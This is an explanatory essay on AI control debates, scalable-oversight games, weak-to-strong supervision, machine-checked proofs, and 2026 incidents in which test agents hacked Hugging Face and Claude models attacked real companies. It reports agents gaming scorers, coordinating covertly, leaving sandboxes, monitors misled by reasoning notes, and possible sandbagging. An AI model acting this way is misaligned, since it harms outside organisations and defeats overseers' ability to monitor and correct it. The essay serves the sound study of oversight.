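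The position's emphasis has changed since 2025. The original essay hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards it, among other things. They now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They believe AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check but is falling behind on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

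That result supports their doubts about fully automated research, but it came from two case studies of mid-2026 models, and they plan to repeat the trials as models improve. The trials also tested papers, while a company that wants a better model needs changes that work, whether or not a reviewer would find them original.

### Models that developers can open and change

Belrose and Pope argued in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that people can control AI more easily than they control each other, and their argument doesn't depend on slow adoption. According to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes, Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI causes human extinction at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that figure along with the pessimists' higher ones, because they think nobody has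 a sound basis for calculating such probabilities.

An employer influences an employee from outside, through pay, praise and the threat of dismissal, and has to guess what the employee really thinks. A developer can read every number inside a neural network and change any of them. The main method of training does this automatically. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. With *w* = 2 and an input of 3, it answers 6, but the right answer is 9. The squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9, and calculus shows how the error changes as *w* changes:

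slope = 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18

Because the slope is negative, raising *w* reduces the error. A step of 0.01 times the slope moves *w* to 2.18 and the answer to 6.54, and the squared error falls to about 6.1. Repeating the step brings the answer as close to 9 as the developer likes. Developers of large models make the same kind of correction to billions of numbers at once, which no employer can do to an employee's brain after each mistake.

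Developers have other advantages over employers. They can copy a model, run it a thousand times in the same situation, changing one detail each time, and return to an earlier version if a change makes it worse. They can also do experiments that law and ethics would forbid on people. A person can keep a secret wish for years without acting on it, but training keeps altering whatever in the network affects its answers, so a hidden aim that made those answers even slightly worse would tend to disappear.

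The usual reply is that developers can see every number in a network without understanding how it works. The training method in the example doesn't require that understanding, which makes it convenient but also means that developers don't learn why the answers improved. Suppose two models give identical answers to 10,000 training questions, one because it is honest and the other because it expects someone to check. They get the same scores, so the scores can't steer training from the dishonest model to the honest one. A hidden aim might still fade if it took up space that the network could use for something else, but developers would be relying on luck.

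In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Mikhail Samin raises the same problem as Bostrom's example of the grins, that a model can learn what people value without adopting those values. The point is sound, but it doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. Training that rewards helpful behaviour across millions of varied situations may well produce models that share people's values more often than models that only understand them.

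Researchers can improve at interpreting neural networks, and they have far better access to a network than neurologists have to a brain. Belrose and Pope are right that this is a large advantage, but it will help only if researchers learn to interpret a dangerous model before companies depend on it.

Access also raises the question of who has control. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In the discussion of Byrnes's reply, one reader argued that jailbreaks show people are still in control, because a person has to carry one out. They do show that the user is in control, but the developer has lost some control to a stranger, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor call training models to refuse a brittle defence against misuse.

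### Risk as a matter of choice

Amodei argues more broadly in his November 2026 essay that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what people do, and is not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. He says no one can reduce the risks to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

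That sentence goes further than the argument before it. Suppose careless development has a 40% chance of ending in disaster and the most careful development possible has a 10% chance. The risk then depends heavily on people's choices, but even the lower risk is far too high. Amodei has good reasons for saying that choices matter, but he also needs to show that at least one of the available choices is safe.

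In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness could make the risk much worse and that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He objects that Amodei states his conclusion about future systems without arguing for it. Competent engineering may be enough for a model that people can test and correct but not for one that can deceive its testers. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz doesn't see what would convince the company of this if it were true.

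This last doubt seems the strongest, because all of Amodei's precautions depend on noticing a problem. Careful training corrects faults that show up in the training scores, and developers hold a model back when they see a warning. Of these precautions, only looking inside the model might reveal a fault that its behaviour conceals, so Amodei's case depends heavily on how reliable that inspection becomes.

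The risk also depends on more than one company. If five companies each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 5%. If one were careless, with a 20% risk, the total would be about 23%, almost all of it from that company. Amodei hopes to raise the others' standards through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people choose Anthropic over another company because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the other company why, and he says it then often becomes more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, although staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

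Mowshowitz agrees that the recruiting effect is real and usually good, but he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. If he is right, the other companies would be copying an inadequate example while everyone moved faster. Amodei runs one of the competing companies and has an obvious interest in believing that the race can end well. He also says that no one should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which is why he wants binding rules.

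### Where the optimists part from the pessimists

Yudkowsky disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens as the capability gap grows. But he doesn't deny that developers can read a model's numbers, and they don't deny that models sometimes deceive people.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a large gap in ability between AI and people who are using it, so they treat oversight as a matter of good tools and sensible limits. Belrose and Pope's argument could hold even with such a gap, since a developer can adjust a system without following its reasoning, but the developer still has to recognise good behaviour in order to reward it. One reader of Byrnes's reply couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope meant systems slightly smarter than the smartest people or much smarter ones. The reader was very optimistic about the former and worried about the latter. A person could accept nearly everything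 in "AI is easy to control" as a description of models near human level and still believe that control becomes a different problem above that level. Much depends on whether AI assistants could help people supervise systems above that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about whether good behaviour in tests is evidence that a model is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem". They expect AI to improve both deception and the methods for detecting it, and they point out that evaluators can look inside a model and that the model has to get past several defences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a system capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to pass the tests by deceiving its evaluators.

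Ordinary engineering depends on having time to learn from failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have decades, because institutions change slowly. Yudkowsky expects that the failures people survive will teach them too little about a fatal one. Amodei agrees with the optimists that control is manageable, but doesn't share their confidence that there will be enough time. He thinks AI is now at its "most treacherous stretch", and wants companies and governments to slow down enough to get through it safely.

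## Whether weaker overseers can supervise more capable systems

Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the optimists depends on how well supervision works as the capability gap between overseer and system grows. Researchers can test this on a small scale by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a less capable overseer, usually with help from other AI systems, supervise a more capable system.

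There are two reasons to hope that such methods will work. First, checking work is often easier than doing it. Second, people wouldn't have to check the most capable system themselves. They could check a model slightly more capable than they are and, once they trust it, use it to check a slightly better one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls such a chain nested scalable oversight and tries to calculate how often it would work.

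### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Their method treats oversight as a game. One AI model plays the Guard, which is the overseer, and another plays the Houdini, which tries to get past it. They rate both players with Elo scores, the system that chess players use, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

H is the Houdini's score and G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time if the scores are equal, about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind, and about 1% if it is 800 points behind.

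Each model also has a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. General capability improves a model's play only within a certain range. A slightly brighter toddler still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Within that range, Engels and colleagues assume that a model's game score rises linearly with its general score.

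The slope of that line strongly affects how often the Guard wins. Suppose the same line describes both players and the Houdini's general score is 400 points higher. If each general point adds half a point to the game score, the Houdini leads by 200 points and the Guard wins 24% of the time. If each general point adds two, the Houdini leads by 800 and the Guard wins 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues measured these lines in four games:

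- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a correct program so that it passes the usual tests but fails on one chosen input, and the Guard has to notice that something is wrong.
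- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the escape worked.

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 general points above the first Guard, using whatever number of steps in the chain worked best.

| Game | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap | Side that gains more from general capability |
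|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Guard |

Debate has by far the highest estimate, at 51.7%, but this is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. For stronger systems, the estimates for those games fall further, while Debate's levels off at about 50%.

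The last column of the table is more encouraging, because in three of the four games general capability improved the Guards' play more than the Houdinis'. Oversight in those games therefore gets easier if both sides become more capable and the capability gap between them stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI will improve both deception and its detection.

### What the scores can't tell us

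The 400-point estimates go beyond the data. The 14 models had general scores between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards little more than half the time, and the 10% figure comes from extending a steep line past that point. The line may well flatten, because stronger Houdinis did better when more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were better hidden, and that advantage runs out once nearly every backdoor works.

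The games are also much simpler than the situations they represent. A person could have spotted many of the backdoors at a glance. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and acting out an escape in a game is much easier than carrying one out. The narrator's tendencies also affected Wargames. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who seems to be a stock character from a chatbot site.

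The scores are therefore better for comparing forms of oversight than for predicting how often any of them would work. Companies could use them to look for forms in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more than the attacker from being smarter, and to avoid those like Backdoor Code, where the attacker gains more.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a more cooperative relationship. At each step, an AI agent either acts alone or asks for help, while the overseer either trusts it or steps in. In one test, the agent had to cross a grid with patches of lava. The overseer didn't know the agent's destination and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava, yet the agent learned to ask for help near lava and reached its goal without touching any. A very weak overseer was enough because the agent benefited from being supervised. But the overseer couldn't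 stop an agent that chose not to ask, and the designers had created its incentive to ask. A large capability gap may therefore be harmless if the system is already aligned, but alignment is what people would want oversight to establish.

### Chains of overseers

Every link in a chain has to hold, so adding links has a cost. It also has a benefit, because each Guard faces a smaller gap. Engels and colleagues worked out the best compromise for the simplest case, in which a point of general capability is worth one point in the game to both sides:

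chance that the chain holds = (1 + 10^((D − C + C ÷ n) ÷ 400))^(−n)

C is the general capability gap between the first Guard and the target system, D is the target's lead over that Guard in the game, and n is the number of steps. In one of the paper's cases, C is 1,500 points. When the game strongly favours Guards, the best number of steps approaches 1,500 × ln 10 ÷ 400, or 8.63, which means nine whole steps.

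Suppose the target's lead in the game is 500 points. If the first Guard supervises the target directly, it succeeds about 5% of the time. A chain of three steps succeeds 85% of the time, and a chain of nine 93%. A tenth step would slightly lower the success rate.

This result depends on an implicit assumption that checking is much easier than doing. The opponent leads the Guard by 1,500 points in general capability but by only 500 in the game, so a Guard exactly as capable as its opponent would be 1,000 points ahead in the game and would win 99.7% of the time. If equally capable players instead have even chances, the chain makes success less likely. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps only 5.8%, because each Guard is still weaker than its opponent and both must win.

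Even a 93% success rate would be a poor safety record. A company that had to repeat the exercise with a new generation of models every six months would probably lose control within five years. By comparison, American regulators want core damage in a nuclear reactor to occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

The researchers measured single contests and multiplied the results instead of running the whole chain, which assumes that failures at each step are independent. Models from the same developer may share blind spots, and then one undetected fault could pass through several links. The games also test only whether a Guard detects a problem, such as a backdoor. The chain needs each supervised model to become a trustworthy Guard for the next one, and the researchers assume that this correction follows from detection.

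### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Another line of research, called weak-to-strong supervision, studies how to correct a stronger model. The weak model acts as a teacher rather than monitoring the strong one for misbehavior. It labels examples as right or wrong, often incorrectly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The researchers want the student to outperform its teacher.

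They measure success between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (student − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.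 The agents did much worse when all nine started without separate directions, because they soon settled on similar ideas.

The best method also worked on tasks the agents hadn't practised on, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

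The team then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but the full report calls it one of their best and gives it a score of 78%, so the method that reached 97% may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the idea badly. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were found on. The models in the main experiment were much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4, with four billion parameters in the student and half a billion in the teacher.

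The 97% is probably too high even for the small models. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever scored well on that test by chance. They also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, but they hadn't predicted any of these exploits, and new ones appeared after they fixed the old ones.

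The experiment involved two kinds of supervision. The small teacher supervised the student with poor labels, which worked very well by the end. The researchers supervised the agents using the correct answers, which they also needed to calculate a ceiling. People who supervise a superintelligent system won't have those answers, so they won't be able to tell whether they have recovered 97% of the gap or 23%.

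The researchers' experience supports the idea that checking is easier than doing. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They don't expect checking to remain easier if agents optimise only for results, and suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Proofs that no person has read

In mathematics, people already rely on results they could not have found or checked themselves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had found, with Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of computer code, and no human-readable version exists, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A day later, the organisations behind the proof-checking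 software declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel checks each step by applying basic rules of logic. It needs no insight into prime numbers, so a longer proof is harder to check but a cleverer one isn't. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a kernel bug let through a false disproof of another well-known conjecture before Lean's developers fixed it.

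Human referees are less dependable, even when a person wrote the proof. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written manuscripts on 6 October 2026 allows a comparison of checked and unchecked work. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. The withdrawals are much weaker evidence that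 Lean prevents errors than the way the checker works, because all three came from one mistake and more than half of the manuscripts had no code.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean code. OpenAI could have avoided much of this uncertainty by waiting until each result had a Lean certificate, as every result did in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August.

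### What people still have to check

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena Project gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but disproving it shows nothing about Fermat's theorem.

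Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different route, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues, without disputing the code, that OpenAI's result on a prize problem from particle physics is of a weak kind that the problem's official description specifically excludes.

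Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already reviewed a definition in Lean's main library, and the checkers first confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. But some statements are so long that people can lose track of what a system has proved, even when every step is correct. A recent machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena Project knows of nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

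Mathematicians can also catch up. One of OpenAI's October papers took 49 pages to prove a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had reduced the argument to half a page. Once a machine has settled whether a result is true, mathematicians can take their time to understand it.

### Work without a checker

Some software can have the same kind of guarantee. De Moura (2026), the creator of the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote a file-compression program and proved that the new code is correct for every possible input. This was possible because people can specify exactly what such a program should do, which they can't do for most of the software that companies write.

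Overseers can check other work by its outcome, though this is slower. Forecasters learn within days whether a storm went where they predicted. A drug trial takes years, but it can show that a medicine works even if nobody understands why. Outcomes are a weaker check when they take longer to arrive, depend more on luck, or come from fewer attempts, so they are little help in judging a ten-year business strategy or a war plan.

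Only some safety research can be scored against known answers. Weak-to-strong supervision could be, and Anthropic acknowledges that it chose the problem because it was unusually easy to automate. Most alignment questions are vaguer. For example, no test set contains the answer to whether a model will still behave well once nobody can stop it, particularly if it deliberately behaves well while people are watching. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge this vaguer work. But people would need some way to know that those methods still worked on questions without known answers, and so far the methods have failed to transfer to a larger model even on a task where the answers are known.

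A company can reduce the problem by dividing the work. If an AI system argues that its successor is safe, a machine can check the code and the statistics, so people only have to read the reasoning that connects them. This saves a lot of effort, but a mistake would be hardest to find in that reasoning.

### A gradual decline or a break

The oversight games show a gradual decline partly because of how the researchers model them. In the Elo formula, the Guard's chance of winning shrinks steadily as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so fitting the formula to the results can't reveal a sudden collapse.

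Even if overseers' chances of success decline steadily as the capability gap widens, oversight can still come to require more effort than is realistic. Suppose an overseer and a system of equal capability have even chances, and overseers look for a flaw independently. With a 400-point gap, a 95% chance that at least one overseer finds the flaw requires about 32 overseers. An 800-point gap requires about 300, and a 1,200-point gap about 3,000. The problem remains one of degree in principle, but each further 400 points requires roughly ten times as many overseers, and no company can keep up that growth.

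If companies can trust each generation of models to supervise the next, the gap between supervisor and supervised could stay about the same at each step, however capable the models become. People, however, don't improve from one generation to the next, so the chain of supervision between them and the newest system gets longer. In the nine-step example, each link holds 99.2% of the time. A chain of about 84 such links would have an even chance of failing.

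In the model, Guards can reach a plateau, the highest skill that a form of oversight allows, while Houdinis keep improving. Beyond that point, smarter Guards no longer help. Engels and colleagues left such plateaus out of their estimates for the four games, so those estimates can't show how close any of the games is to that point.

So far, whether weaker overseers can supervise a stronger system has depended more clearly on the kind of work than on the system's level of capability. Mathematicians can rely on a proof from a system far better at proving theorems than they are, provided they can understand the statement being proved. In business strategy or safety research, nobody has shown that weak overseers can reliably judge a much stronger system, and the most impressive experiment relied on an answer key. A company could therefore supervise the same AI system well when it proves theorems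 but hardly at all when it recommends a strategy or judges whether its own successor is safe.

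## Whether good behaviour in tests predicts behaviour that matters

Companies judge whether a new AI model is safe mostly by watching what it does in made-up situations. They also look at how earlier, weaker models behaved. Both methods assume that behaviour carries over, from tests to real use or from one model to the next. In 2026 several models attacked real organisations during security tests, and the investigations that followed are the best evidence so far on whether that assumption holds.

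### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (computing environments cut off from other systems and the internet). OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI found signs on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

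OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software, and the notes became a message board. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

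Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A test with only solvable tasks might have shown almost none of this behaviour.

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers and expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in to help the others. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own scores, which is hard to explain if each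 agent was only trying to get a high score for itself.

OpenAI calls this an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The combination was unusual, but the agents' earlier behaviour did predict what happened, and the company failed to act on it. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another during training in May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the improvised message board, and they decided that the test didn't need to stop. By early July, agents had taken control of the software service and overloaded it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared.

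OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training of the main model involved, partly because some of the cheating had earned rewards. In early experiments, adding the instructions and tools that customers' models run with in ordinary use cut the tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of its previous level. That is a large improvement, but 1% of 700 attackers is still seven, and a single agent was enough to set up the message board.

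### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July disclosed three similar incidents. In August it found a fourth, in records the first search had missed. It later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In all four incidents, Claude's task was to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of the test environment, which an outside partner had built, let them reach the real internet.

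- Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, published malicious software in a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into a system that had nothing to do with the exercise. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
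- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It noted that the company was real, attacked it anyway, downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but the command for abandoning the task didn't work. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read someone's personal information.

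### Misconfiguration or misalignment

Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It later withdrew that explanation, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. TechSpot quotes the company as admitting to a "failure of operational security" and acknowledging that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

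Some security specialists still prefer the first explanation. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face attack more of a containment story than an attacker story, and his *When AI doesn't know the target is real* draws the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. He is right about prevention, since a properly sealed test environment would have protected everyone outside it. But some seal will eventually fail, so we also want to know what a model does when that happens.

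Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the systems it was attacking were simulated. If it attacked them only because it believed this, evidence that they were real should have changed its actions. Anthropic checked this by going back to points in the record, editing what the model had just seen and letting it continue. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real system just before the model settled on its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of the replays, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet kept it from uploading the software there.

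Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. Its earlier work seems to have influenced how it interpreted new information. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

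This is good evidence that the model's stated belief doesn't fully explain its behaviour. It doesn't show what the model believed, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. They also used other AI models to grade most of the results. When they searched the model's internal activity for doubts it hadn't written down, they found only weak hints.

Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It had already accepted that the company was real, so signs of this made no difference. Its fault was that it never asked whether it had permission. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

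In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is the clearest reason to doubt that misconfiguration explains everything. The two explanations are compatible, since misconfiguration explains how the models reached outside systems and misalignment explains why they attacked them.

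Anthropic now describes the misalignment as biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they did from people. The incidents are therefore poor evidence for or against the treacherous turn, in which a system conceals its aims until nobody can stop it. They do show that a model can do serious harm without such a plan.

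### Why the tests gave no warning

Anthropic had tested all the released models involved, and none of those tests revealed misalignment this severe. The three incidents it disclosed in July occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random batch of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those six.

But more runs would have been an inefficient way to find the problem. Anthropic later built simulated exercises with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the situation was real. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of those runs. The situation had been rare, and the company had never tested it because nobody had thought of it. The 82% is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because another AI system was adjusting the scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

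Anthropic gave the same exercise to seven other models. It also gave all eight some programming tasks they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
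| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the other, although both measure whether it will cross a boundary to finish a task. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. A company that had run only the sandbox test would have thought it almost perfectly behaved. The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2, where 0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly, though eight models are too few for a precise figure.

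Developers also can't safely predict a new model's behaviour from that of earlier models. The results of Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 gave no sign that Mythos 5 would reach 82%, and the more capable Mythos 5.1 then fell back to 33%. It is encouraging, though, that misbehaviour doesn't simply rise with capability.

Anthropic's tests at the time were also too coarse to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 it should release. One had been trained partly on impossible tasks, with rewards for accepting failure, and the other hadn't. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

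Developers also have to know whether a model can tell a test from real life. In every simulated run where Anthropic's models did severe harm, they had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that is reckless only in simulations harms nobody, so these results may overstate the danger, but Mythos 5 had treated the real internet as a simulation. Suppose a model behaves recklessly in 30% of the tasks it takes to be fake, and never otherwise. If it does a million real tasks a day and mistakes one in 1,000 for a fake one, it will act recklessly 300 times a day. The rate of recklessness in tests matters less than how often the model mistakes real tasks for fake ones, which nobody has measured well.

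Researchers worry more about the opposite error, in which a model recognises a test and may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that its models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic added that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to face less monitoring afterwards. So a model that recognises a test can look more or less dangerous than it is, and developers often can't tell which.

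### When written reasoning stops being evidence

Investigators learned much of what they know about these incidents from the models' written reasoning, the notes a model produces for itself while it works. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer. Such notes can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the final answer, as long as training doesn't teach the model to leave it out of the notes too.

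A developer could easily teach a model to hide its shortcuts by accident. Suppose that training lowers the model's score whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might only stop mentioning them. Mentions would drop sharply either way, so counting them would not show how much the model's behaviour had improved.

This could happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. If it takes the same shortcut in two attempts but writes about it in only one, the penalty lowers only that attempt's score, so training makes silence more likely. The same would happen if a developer trained a model until a monitor stopped raising alarms.

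Honest-looking notes can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it concluded from the notes that everything was simulated. With the notes removed, it flagged about half. The opposite happened with the research model, where the monitor detected the problem only because the model had written about the harm, and found nothing wrong in the actions alone. A company should therefore check records both with and without the model's written reasoning, although a model that gave misleading reasons for harmless-looking actions could still pass both checks.

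Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after the incidents to catch this kind of behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that they would catch a new kind.

### What carries over from training

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good behaviour learned in training to carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model only to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, yet its own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

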